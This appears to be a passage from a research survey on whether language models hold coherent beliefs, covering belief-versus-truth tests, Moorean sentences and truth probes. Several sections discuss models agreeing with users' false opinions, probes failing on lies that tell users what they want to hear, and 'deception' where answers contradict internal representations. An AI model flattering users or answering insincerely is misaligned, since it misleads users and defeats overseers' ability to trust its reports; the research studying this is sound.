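Here β is the strength of the prior. With N = 8 and β = 1, the average judgment is 0.8θ + 0.1. A probability of 0.9 becomes 0.82 and its complement, 0.1, becomes 0.18, so the pair still adds up to 1. Three equally likely options become about 0.37 each and add up to 1.10. A coherent belief can therefore produce incoherent reports, and more repetitions will not remove the error. This kind of bias would help explain why Jev's total over three labels exceeds 1, but not why Qwen tends to reject both a claim and its negation.

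Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separated sensitivity to wording from lasting incoherence in seven recent models. One type of question concerned a news source that might be careful or careless. The probability that its report is true should follow from the model's answers to simpler questions:

P(true) = P(careful) × P(true if careful) + P(careless) × P(true if careless).

A model that answers 0.6, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 to the four questions on the right should give the report a 0.70 probability of being true. An answer of 0.80 would be inconsistent with those answers. Potash asked each question in a separate conversation and repeated some of them in three wordings. Differences that remained across the wordings counted as persistent incoherence, and the rest counted as noise.

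GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 missed by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both missed by the same, larger amount, but for different reasons. GLM's errors mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would help. Many of Gemini's errors persisted across wordings, which makes it harder to attribute one credence to the model on those questions. In every model, larger inconsistencies were associated with less accurate answers, so an inconsistency can be a sign of error even when nobody knows the correct answer. However, the evidence was included in these questions, and a model might be more or less coherent about facts it learned in training.

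### Consistency in a growing conversation

Separate conversations cannot show whether a model's view changes as it writes. *From Drift to Coherence*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, reports that when researchers repeatedly asked models for sequences of answers, the models' probabilities fluctuated but settled over time. A measurement early in a sequence could therefore differ from a later one even without new evidence.

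Changes of this kind are hard to interpret on ordinary questions, because a model that switches from a wrong answer to the right one is inconsistent but has also corrected a mistake. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models on the Logical Conversation*, avoided this problem by writing multiple-choice questions where any option the model chose was correct. They then checked whether the model kept the same belief after the conversation continued.

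Size alone did not make models more consistent, but further pre-training on code and mathematical text helped. The same training led to more logical failures, and Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that consistent belief and superficially consistent text do not necessarily go together. A model's written reasoning could therefore mislead a user who reads it as a record of how the model's belief developed, even when every sentence fits the one before it.

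## When a question about belief is answered as a question about truth

Comparing a model's answers to "Is it true?" and "Do you believe it?" makes sense only if the model treats them as different questions. Several experiments test whether models distinguish belief from truth, but they concern the beliefs of a user or a fictional character, not the model's own. These experiments are easy to grade because, for example, when a user has just stated a belief, the prompt contains the correct answer to a question about it. Questions about a model's own beliefs have no known correct answers to grade against.

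### "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?"

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known of these tests, the Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation (KaBLE). It contains 1,000 statements from ten subjects, including history, mathematics and medicine. Half are true, and the rest are true statements with a key detail changed to make them false. The test uses these statements in 13 tasks, for a total of 13,000 questions.

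In one task, the user says "I believe that p" and then asks "Do I believe that p?" The model can choose "Yes", "No" or "Undeterminable". The right answer is "Yes", whether or not p is true, because the user has just stated the belief.

The full study, described in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025), covered 24 models and appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2% of the time when the user's belief was true, but 64.4% of the time when it was false. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

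James Zou, the senior author, gives an example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction they, the user, believe humans use. ChatGPT asks for clarification and explains that the idea is a myth, but doesn't acknowledge that the user believes it.

A lack of factual knowledge cannot explain such answers. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), the newer models in the study (GPT-4o and those released after it) correctly judged 91.5% of the false statements when asked to check them. A model that took a false claim to be true would probably be more willing to confirm that the user believed it.

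The models did much better with other people's beliefs than with the user's. When a belief was false, the newer models were right 95% of the time about people such as James and Mary, but 62.6% of the time about the user. Their accuracy was 1.6% lower for false beliefs than for true ones when the belief was another person's, and 34.3% lower when it was the user's. For older models, the drops were 15.5% and 38.6%.

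Zou concludes that models don't have a good mental model of the user. But the newer ones can evidently distinguish belief from truth, since they do so when the belief is Mary's. A more specific explanation is that training teaches models to correct users' misconceptions. A user who says they believe something false seems to need correcting, while a report about Mary's beliefs does not. The researchers also suspect that training puts factual accuracy and helpfulness ahead of everything else.

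However, models do not always correct users. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) compares requests to verify a claim with ordinary requests for information that contain the same kind of error. Models answering the ordinary requests often fail to object to errors they can recognize. When they do object, they tend to mix agreement with correction, so the user may miss the objection.

In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), seven models agreed with incorrect opinions an average of 13.6% more often when the prompt attributed those opinions to "I" rather than "they". Models may treat "I believe that p" as an invitation to discuss p rather than as information about the user. That would explain two seemingly opposite errors: agreeing with a false claim and denying that the user believes it.

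KaBLE's question may encourage this reading, because people rarely say "I believe that p" and then ask whether they believe it. A listener looking for a sensible reason for the question might take it as a request for an opinion on p. Adding "really" makes this reading more tempting, and when the question was "Do I really believe that p?", Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs fell from 94.2% to 63.6%. Dolan suggests that models may be relying on superficial patterns, but "really" changes the question, since people use it to ask whether someone is sincere or has thought the matter through.

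High scores need care too, because a model that said "Yes" to everything would get full marks on this task.

### Eighteen ways to state a belief

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave the same task to ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They used 18 expressions, including "believe", "suppose", "vaguely remember" and "seriously doubt". For example, the user might say "I suppose that p" and ask "Do I suppose that p?" The right answer was again always "Yes". Nguyen and Salim measured the gap between a model's accuracy on true claims and on false ones.

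Averaged over the ten models, the gap was 28 percentage points for "believe", 49 for "am certain" and 50 for "vaguely remember". For "seriously doubt" it was −14, so the models did worse when the claim was true. Gaps also varied between models. For "believe", they ranged from 3 points for Gemma 3 27B to 61 for Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, although the Qwen model belongs to a newer family.

Six of the expressions gave the user's confidence as a percentage. When that confidence was 80% or lower, the five largest models confirmed what the user had said at least 73% of the time. At 100%, their accuracy on false claims dropped by 18 to 48 points, while their accuracy on true claims changed by less than 5 points. This may be because a user who claims to be certain of something false seems most in need of correction.

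Nguyen and Salim attribute the errors to *task confusion*, meaning that the models can report what the user believes but instead check whether the claim is true and answer accordingly. To test this, Nguyen and Salim had another model sort 9,000 samples of written reasoning by strategy. In the largest group, 42.9% of the samples, the model checked the facts. In one example, the user supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B replied that it was Urban II, that the rulers were Muslim, and that the answer was therefore "No".

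When the claim was false, the models were right in 25.1% of the samples in which they checked the facts and 75.8% of the others. This correlation doesn't show that fact-checking caused the errors, since some feature of the prompt could lead a model both to check the facts and to answer wrongly. Nguyen and Salim therefore added instructions that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the ten models.

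| What the user said | No instruction | Required | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim, with "believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| False claim, with "vaguely remember" | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| False claim, with "am 80% confident" | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| False claim, with "seriously doubt" | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |
| True claim, with "seriously doubt" | 54.4 | 43.6 | 62.6 | 78.1 |

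Forbidding fact-checking raised accuracy on false claims by about 32 points for the four positive verbs, while permitting it raised accuracy by less than 9. All three instructions mention "the user's stated belief", so that reminder cannot explain the difference. This is strong evidence for task confusion. The models must already have been able to do the task, because one sentence of instruction cannot have taught them what a belief is. Many errors remained, though, especially for "vaguely remember".

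The results for "seriously doubt" show more precisely which question the models answered. If a user doubts a true claim, a model that answers "Is the claim true?" will say "Yes", which is correct by accident, while a model that answers "Is the user right?" will wrongly say "No". Without instructions, the models were less accurate on true claims than on false ones, which suggests that they often judged the user's attitude. But requiring fact-checking also lowered their accuracy on false claims, from 69.1% to 61.2%. This would happen if they sometimes judged only the claim, so they probably make both substitutions.

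For a positive belief, the two substitutions give the same answer, because a user who believes p is right exactly when p is true.

Even ordinary uses of belief verbs can hint at whether a claim is true. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open models on stories about a character who may not know that an object has moved. Both models and people were more likely to attribute a false belief to the character when the text used "thinks" than when it described where the character looks. The effect was about as large in people as in the average model. Some linguists hold that "John thinks that p" weakly suggests that p is false, since a speaker who took p to be true could have said "knows". "Do you believe that p?" might carry a similar hint, which could shift a model's answer towards "No" for reasons unrelated to its beliefs.

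### Attention to the claim

Nguyen and Salim also looked for signs of fact-checking inside the models. As a model processes each token, it draws on information from earlier ones, and its *attention* weights determine how much each of them contributes. Every layer has many *attention heads* that do this in parallel, and the weights within a head add up to 1. The researchers measured the share of attention at the prompt's last token that went to the words of the claim, averaged over all heads and layers.

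Among false claims, the share of attention on the claim was higher on average when the model answered wrongly. The difference was clear in nine of the ten models, even after accounting for the claim's length. In Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, the share was 7.1% for wrong answers and 3.8% for right ones. Attention to the claim might cause the wrong answers or just accompany them.

To find out, the researchers weakened the attention while the models wrote their answers. A head computes a score s for each earlier token and gives it a weight proportional to exp(s). For the tokens of the claim, the researchers replaced this with

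exp(s + α), where α is negative.

Setting α to −2 reduces a claim token's weight relative to the other tokens to about 14% of its original size. This setting was the best of four for Llama 3.1 8B and raised the model's accuracy on users' false beliefs from 59% to 71%.

A general tendency to say "Yes" cannot explain most of the model's improvement. The researchers checked this by asking it whether the same claims were true, where "No" is the right answer for false ones, and its accuracy fell only from 83% to 80%.

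The method did not work in the other nine models. Eight changed by at most about one point, and Llama 3.2 3B got worse at both tasks. A similar cause is still possible in those models, because the intervention weakened only the direct attention from the answer to the claim. The model could still use information about the claim that had already passed into the rest of the prompt. The experiment supports Nguyen and Salim's conclusion that attention to the claim matters in at least one model, but nothing broader.

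*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that designs and runs experiments on other models. In one example, a model has learned that the 2026 World Cup final is in New Jersey, but the prompt says that James believes it is in Los Angeles. The model may then answer "New Jersey" when asked where James believes the final is, or "Los Angeles" when asked where it actually is. The system found such errors in GPT, Gemini, Claude and several open models.

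In the small model Pythia-1B, the system identified separate attention heads for the two questions. Switching off one head cut accuracy on questions about the character's belief from 86% to 34% but left accuracy on questions about the facts at 71%. Switching off three other heads cut accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on the character's belief to 100%. The model apparently computes both answers, and the two compete.

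Amplifying the attention heads suited to the kind of question improved the model's answers. One prompt said that a speaker wrongly believed hydrogen had atomic number 3, then asked what the speaker thought. The unmodified model answered "1", the true number, but it answered "3" after the system amplified the head for other people's beliefs. The system detected the kind of question with a probe on the model's activations, so nobody had to choose the heads by hand.

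The separate heads emerged during pre-training, before anyone had trained the model to be a helpful assistant. Post-training therefore cannot be the only source of the confusion, although it may explain why models do so much worse with the user's beliefs than with Mary's. The model is also so small that the results may have little bearing on how current assistants work.

### Moorean sentences

Another way to test whether models connect belief with truth is to show them sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which can be true but which nobody can sensibly assert. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on such sentences, each with and without reasoning before the answer. Eleven were open models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and the other was Claude Haiku 5.5.

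They selected 200 simple claims from candidates that a language model had generated, and turned each into three sentences spoken by a character called Robin:

- a coherent sentence, such as "The side gate is closed, but that's okay"
- a Moorean sentence, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that"
- a contradiction, such as "The side gate is closed, but it isn't".

The models had to say whether Robin's sentence made sense. Except for Claude Haiku with reasoning, they accepted the coherent sentences most often, the Moorean ones less often, and the contradictions least often, as people did in an earlier experiment. With reasoning, Qwen and Haiku rejected the Moorean sentences, while K2 and Gemma still accepted them about half the time.

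A model could do this by recognizing a familiar string of words, so the researchers reworded the second half or inserted other material between the halves. Each model family accepted the altered sentences no more often than the originals, though a few individual models accepted some rewordings more often.

They also kept the words the same and changed what Robin was doing. In the new version, a teacher asks students to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads out "The side gate is closed" from hers and adds "but I don't believe that". This makes sense because reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit the reader to it. The table shows how much the classroom setting changed the rate of "Yes" answers, in percentage points.

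| Robin's sentence | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moorean, with the first half read from the worksheet | +53 | +40 |
| Coherent | +6 | +15 |
| Moorean, with a first half that is not on the worksheet | −4 | +10 |

The classroom made models somewhat more lenient in general when they did not reason, but most of the increase was specific to the sentence Robin read aloud. Most of the models therefore respond to the difference between asserting something and reading it aloud.

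It is less certain whether they work this out from Robin's state of mind. Philosophers have written about Moore's paradox since the 1940s, and it probably appears often in the models' training data. The Qwen models and Haiku named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning.

To investigate, Zheng and colleagues compared each model's expectations about speakers with its conclusions as a listener. They described 12 situations that combine facts about the world, Robin's evidence, her belief and what she is doing. First, the model rated how likely Robin was to say each of four things in each situation: the claim, its negation, "I don't know" or the Moorean sentence. Separately, the researchers told the model what Robin had said and asked how likely she was to be in each situation. A consistent listener should follow Bayes' rule:

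P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation).

If Robin would never say a sentence in a given situation, the last factor is zero, so hearing the sentence should rule out that situation, however common it is.

Most models broke this rule. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe, but it looks dangerous and she believes it isn't safe. As speakers, most models expected her to say "It is not safe" and ruled out the Moorean sentence "It is safe, but I don't believe that". As listeners, they took that sentence as a sign that she might be in this situation.

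Across model families, the listener accepted between 2% and 34% of the situations that the speaker had ruled out. With reasoning, this rose to between 27% and 58%. Only 4 of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting matched in every situation.

The mismatch may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the researchers treated low speaker ratings as zero. Suppose Robin would say the Moorean sentence 3% of the time in the walkway situation and 0.3% of the time in each of the other eleven, and all twelve are equally common. By Bayes' rule, hearing the sentence should raise the probability of the walkway situation from 8% to 48%. A rating of 3% is below every threshold the researchers used, so they would have counted this correct inference as an error.

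Other evidence supports Zheng and colleagues' conclusion, however. When they sorted 1,741 samples of reasoning by type, they found none that went from Robin's evidence and belief to what she could properly assert. When the sentence had no context, models rejected it in 70% of the samples by citing the paradox or the rule that sincere assertion implies belief. When the context made the sentence acceptable, models usually reinterpreted it, for example as describing an inner conflict. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect what determines the answer, but the samples fit their view that models have learned the paradox as a fact about certain sentences.

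The models are also making a prediction about Robin when they answer about the "speaker" in this experiment. The experiment didn't test what the models themselves assert or say they believe. A model could recognize that Robin's sentence is odd and still say in one conversation that the gate is closed, then deny in another that it has any beliefs about the gate.

Most models also expected Robin to say what she believed, even when the belief was false and her own evidence was against it. This agrees with KaBLE's finding that newer models rarely confuse truth with belief when the believer is a third person.

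### From the user's beliefs to the model's own

A model might answer "Do you believe that p?" by checking whether p is true and reporting the result, as Nguyen and Salim's models often did with questions about the user. Its answers to "Is p true?" and "Do you believe that p?" would then agree almost perfectly, even though it had used no information about itself.

A model that answers a question about a user's belief by saying what is true will make an error whenever the user is wrong. If it answered questions about its own beliefs this way, it would usually be right, since a speaker who judges that p is true normally believes p. Grading the answers would therefore not reveal which question the model had answered. People who follow Gareth Evans's procedure, which is to decide whether they believe p by considering whether p is true, give the same answers, but they know that the question is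 about their own minds, whereas a model that confuses the two tasks has only answered a different question.

This matters a great deal to someone who sees the agreement as a sign of self-knowledge. Someone who only wants to know what the model takes to be true gets the same verdict on p either way.

None of these experiments shows that models confuse the two questions when asked about themselves. Newer models treat "I believe" and "Mary believes" so differently that results for either may not carry over to "you believe". If models check a user's claim because they have learned to correct users, they should be less likely to do so when the user has claimed nothing. Questions about the model, unlike questions about Mary, can also trigger trained disclaimers. On the other hand, the prompt states the user's belief but not the model's, so the model cannot answer by repeating the prompt, and checking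 the claim is an obvious alternative.

Researchers could test for this confusion by asking a model whether it believes a claim that nobody can settle, such as that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. Only a model that answers about itself should give a firm "No". They could also ask "Do you believe that p?" using Nguyen and Salim's instructions. If forbidding fact-checking made the answers less accurate about the world, or replaced them with disclaimers, the model had probably been answering by checking the claim.

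## Probes that disagree with answers

A model's activations can provide evidence about what it takes to be true that does not depend on the words it writes. A *truth probe* uses these activations to estimate whether a statement is true. When a model answers "Yes" and the probe indicates "No", the explanation is usually more mundane than the model knowing the truth and saying otherwise.

### Training a truth probe

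In 2023 the computer scientists Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained truth probes on 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the method for LLaMA 30B, an early open model from Meta. It has four steps:

1. Label each statement as true or false. For example, "Tripoli is a city in Libya" gets a 1 and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" gets a 0.
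2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer for the last word. Information in these models flows only forward, so earlier words cannot reflect the whole statement.
3. Train the probe to turn those activations into a number between 0 and 1 that is as close as possible to the label. The model's own weights do not change.
4. Test the probe on statements about a subject that was not in its training data.

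The simplest kind of probe is *linear*. It computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the list of activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Suppose a model had only two activations, 2 and 1, and the probe had weights 1.5 and −1, with b = −0.5. Then z = 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 and p = 0.82, so the probe classifies the statement as true. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but the calculation is the same. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a *truth direction*.

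The LLaMA probes were small neural networks, not linear probes. They classified 69% to 97% of statements correctly, depending on the subject and the layer. They did best on statements about capital cities, which overlapped heavily with another set of statements in the training data.

The labels in this procedure record whether each claim is true, not whether the model believes it, since the model's beliefs are what the researchers want to find out. The researchers therefore have to assume that the model believes the easy truths in the probe's training data, and that whatever the probe picks up there also marks the model's beliefs about other claims.

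### Learning without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) tries to probe language models without using labels. Its method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), uses the fact that a claim and its negation cannot both be true.

They turned each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the model's activations for both. The texts differ in their last word as well as in their truth, so the researchers subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts. They then trained a probe to give each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text, while making the sum of two penalties as small as possible:

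consistency = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)².

The table shows the penalties for four possible outputs.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.0025 | 0.81 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

A probe trained with only the consistency penalty could reach a total penalty of zero by giving every text 0.5, and one trained with only the confidence penalty could do so by giving every text 0. After training, the probability that the answer is "Yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. If p⁺ is 0.80 and p⁻ is 0.30, that probability is 0.75.

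Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the total penalty unchanged, so the penalties do not determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers and kept the better one. They describe a way to avoid this in principle, but their published accuracies depend on the correct answers at this one step.

On average over ten sets of questions and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 62.8% of the time, or 67.2% after the researchers shifted the cutoff between "Yes" and "No" so that half the answers were "Yes". A probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time.

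The result that attracted most interest came from a test in which the researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's activations apparently still distinguished right answers from wrong ones when its output did so less well.

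These results are now mainly of historical interest, because they established the idea of reading what a model represents as true separately from its answers. All of the models are long outdated, and the only one built like today's chat models, GPT-J, reached just 62% with CCS.

### Disagreement without deception

In *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023), Liu, Casper and colleagues examined the kinds of disagreement between probes and answers. They used two early open models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and three sets of questions, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from web searches), SciQ (science exam questions, cut down to one right and one wrong answer) and CREAK (crowdsourced claims, some true and some false). They compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers with the output of a linear probe trained on labeled examples. The table gives the percentage correct.

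| | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, answers | 61.8 | 76.1 | 51.1 |
| GPT2-XL, probe | 62.9 | 78.8 | 63.5 |
| GPT-J, answers | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-J, probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |

The probes did better every time, but averages do not show why, so Liu and colleagues sorted the questions by the probability that the model and the probe each assigned to the correct answer. They counted a probability below one-third as confidently wrong, above two-thirds as confidently right, and anything between as uncertain.

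| | Answer confidently wrong | Answer uncertain | Answer confidently right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe confidently right | "Deception" | Heterogeneity | Agreement |
| Probe uncertain | Model confabulation | Agreement | Heterogeneity |
| Probe confidently wrong | Agreement | Probe confabulation | Probe error |

A model asked "Is Sting a police officer?" might give "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20, while the probe gives "yes" only a 0.1 chance of being correct. This would count as "deception", which Liu and colleagues put in quotation marks because they do not claim that the models intend anything. *Confabulation* means that one measure is confident in a wrong answer while the other is uncertain. *Heterogeneity* means that the model and the probe do well on different questions.

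Most disagreements occurred where either the probe or the answer was uncertain. On BoolQ and SciQ, the probe and the answer rarely disagreed when both were confident, and the answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK produced many cases of "deception", and it also produced many probe errors. But both models' answers on CREAK were no more accurate than chance, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably have changed these results. A poor prompt is a simpler explanation of the "deception" cases than hidden knowledge.

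A probe can be more accurate than a model's answers without revealing anything the model knows. In an invented example, a model answers 100 obscure questions and gives each chosen answer a probability of 0.90, while a well-calibrated probe gives the opposite answer 0.55. The opposite answer is then right about 55 times, so the probe is about ten percentage points more accurate than the model. The model is badly overconfident, but this doesn't make it insincere, because an insincere answer has to contradict something the model believes, and a slight lean in its activations is not a belief.

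This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that their probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, while GPT-J's answers were reasonably calibrated only on SciQ. The probes also had the advantage of being trained on labeled examples that the models had not seen. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe still led by 1.7 points on BoolQ.

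The probes also missed some of what the models could express. A weighted average of the probe's and the model's probabilities was more accurate than the probe alone in four of the six combinations, and reached 90.5% accuracy for GPT-J on SciQ. Adding the model's answer could not have helped if the probe had already captured all of the model's knowledge.

### A verdict lost at the cutoff

In newer models, an answer can conceal a correct judgment in another way. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave small models a list of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed, and the rest each differed from a valid conclusion by a single change of meaning.

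The smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, answered "YES" all 1,200 times. A probe trained on arguments with other logical structures separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964. Someone who compared only these two results would conclude that the model encodes whether a conclusion is valid but that its answers don't reflect this.

But the model's output probabilities already contained most of the information. "YES" always scored higher than "NO", but by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid, and this margin alone had an AUROC of 0.887. The margins were too high overall, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above the point where the answer would flip. Moving the cutoff raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using the activations. Showing the model four solved examples had almost the same effect, mainly by bringing the average margin down to the cutoff.

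| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers correct | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Correct after moving the cutoff | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the output margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8-billion-parameter model's written answers were worse than the 4-billion-parameter model's largely because 113 of its replies contained neither "YES" nor "NO". A careless reader could also mistake this failure for concealed knowledge.

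The probe still had a small advantage. The 4-billion-parameter model made 82 errors, and the probe gave the right verdict on 52 of them. Villuri and colleagues use "concealment" only for cases where a probe gives the right verdict and the output margin does not. They found little concealment by that definition, but they used artificial problems and tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

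A constant bias toward "YES" also distorts the credence that Hofweber and colleagues define from the probabilities of assent and dissent. For the smallest model, this credence would exceed 0.5 for every conclusion, valid or not, but would still rank most of them correctly. The 0.6B model had the bias after pre-training alone, so post-training is not its source. Larger models can have such biases too. Qwen3.8-27B tends to favor "No" for both a claim and its negation, which looks like a similar offset in the other direction.

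### What else a probe might have learned

Levinstein and Herrmann question whether probes detect truth at all. In their first test, they took probes trained on statements such as "The earth orbits the sun" and applied them to negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracy over three layers of LLaMA 30B.

| Test statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
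|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated, after training on affirmative statements about other subjects | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated, after adding the affirmative versions and negations from the other column | 53–60% | 57–63% |

An accuracy of 37% is worse than guessing. A probe that had learned to recognize familiar associations, such as the earth with orbiting the sun, would mislabel negated sentences, because they still contain the association.

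CCS did no better. On pairs of plain sentences and their negations, its accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%, and 50% is the lowest possible score when researchers keep the better of two readings. Yet the penalties were close to zero. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so it had learned to detect the word "not". Subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent this. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS assumes truth is the most prominent difference left once the difference in wording is removed, but it may not be.

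Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more varied training data would probably fix the trouble with negation. Their deeper objection is that researchers can only label claims whose truth is settled. Among such claims, the true ones are almost always also widely believed, easy to verify online, and accepted by scientists. A probe that detected any of these properties instead of truth would pass the usual tests.

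Many people believe the false claim that people use only 10% of their brains. A probe that had learned to detect common beliefs instead of truth might classify this claim as true. If the model answered "No, that is a myth", a researcher could then wrongly conclude that it secretly accepts the myth. Errors in the labels make this problem worse. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's data labels the claim that humans have five senses as a scientific fact. This is a textbook simplification, so a probe scores better on such items by matching textbooks than by matching reality.

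Removing the labels does not remove the problem. For any claim x and any property P, the laws of probability guarantee that

P(x is true and has P) + P(x is false or lacks P) = 1.

A probe for "true and commonly believed" satisfies the consistency condition as well as a probe for truth does. Checking probes against more laws of probability would exclude some rival properties, but far from all.

Villuri and colleagues measured how much of their probe's success came from plausibility. They removed the premises, so that no model could tell whether the conclusion followed, and a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises present. When a negation made the conclusion invalid, a probe reached 0.933 from the conclusion alone, perhaps because the negated sentences sounded odd. When the invalid conclusion used the same words with their roles exchanged, a probe reached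 only 0.592 without the premises, but 0.915 with them. So the probe detected whether conclusions followed from premises, but an average over all the items would overstate how well.

In another test, models wrote their own conclusions, and simple features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness better than the models' activations did. For the 4-billion-parameter model, these features reached an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, which a reader can recognize from the text alone.

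In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative statements classified such statements almost perfectly from the fourth layer on. Between layers 4 and 10, they misclassified almost all the negated versions, but in the middle layers they handled both. A high training score therefore does not show that a probe is at a layer where it will generalize. This early-layer problem cannot fully explain the probe failures Levinstein and Herrmann found in LLaMA 30B, because they used the last layer and two others near it.

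*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on one kind of truth worked well on most others, including definitions, empirical facts, logic and statements about fiction. They failed on two kinds of lying, including telling users what they want to hear. A probe can therefore work on almost every ordinary test and still fail on insincere answers, where researchers most need it. The paper attributes this pattern to a range of truth directions in the same model, some general and some specific to one domain.

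Probes and P(True) are also sensitive to rewording. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) rephrased statements to make them less like pre-training text while keeping their meaning. It concludes that both methods depend on superficial resemblance to that text.

The choice of training examples can also make it impossible to isolate truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes trained only on cases where the model complies with its instructions. If the prescribed answer always matches the truth in those cases, the probe may learn to detect either the prescribed answer or the truth. It fails when the two differ, even though the activations still contain information about the truth.

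There is some evidence that probes measure more than common opinion or the researchers' labels. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that after models were trained on false documents, their activations for the false claims came to resemble those for true ones. The probe's output changed with what the model had learned, even though the facts were the same. Still, the false claims may only have become more familiar, and *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* warns that its own truth probes might track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

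### Four standards for a belief

Even a probe that tracked truth perfectly would not necessarily reveal a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to a forecaster whose uncle gives stock tips that are always wrong. The forecaster predicts the opposite of each tip, so the forecasts are accurate. All the information in them comes from the uncle, but the uncle does not believe them and buys stocks according to his own view.

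A probe's probabilities may also differ from the model's credence, because training rewards the probe for its own accuracy rather than for matching that credence. CCS pushes the probe toward extreme probabilities however unsure the model is. Outputs of 0.60 and 0.40 for a statement and its negation carry a penalty of 0.16, while outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 carry a penalty of only 0.0001.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards, each a matter of degree, for deciding whether something inside a model is like a belief.

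- *Accuracy*: the representation should usually be right about claims on which the model ought to have true beliefs, such as well-known facts. Otherwise it could not help explain why the model performs well.
- *Coherence*: it should roughly obey logic and probability, extend to combinations such as "p and q", and stay the same when a sentence is reworded. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same verdict.
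- *Uniformity*: one method of reading it should work for cities, numbers and people alike. If truth pointed one way for cities and the opposite way for numbers, researchers could not read the model's view on a new subject.
- *Use*: the model should rely on the representation when it decides what to write.

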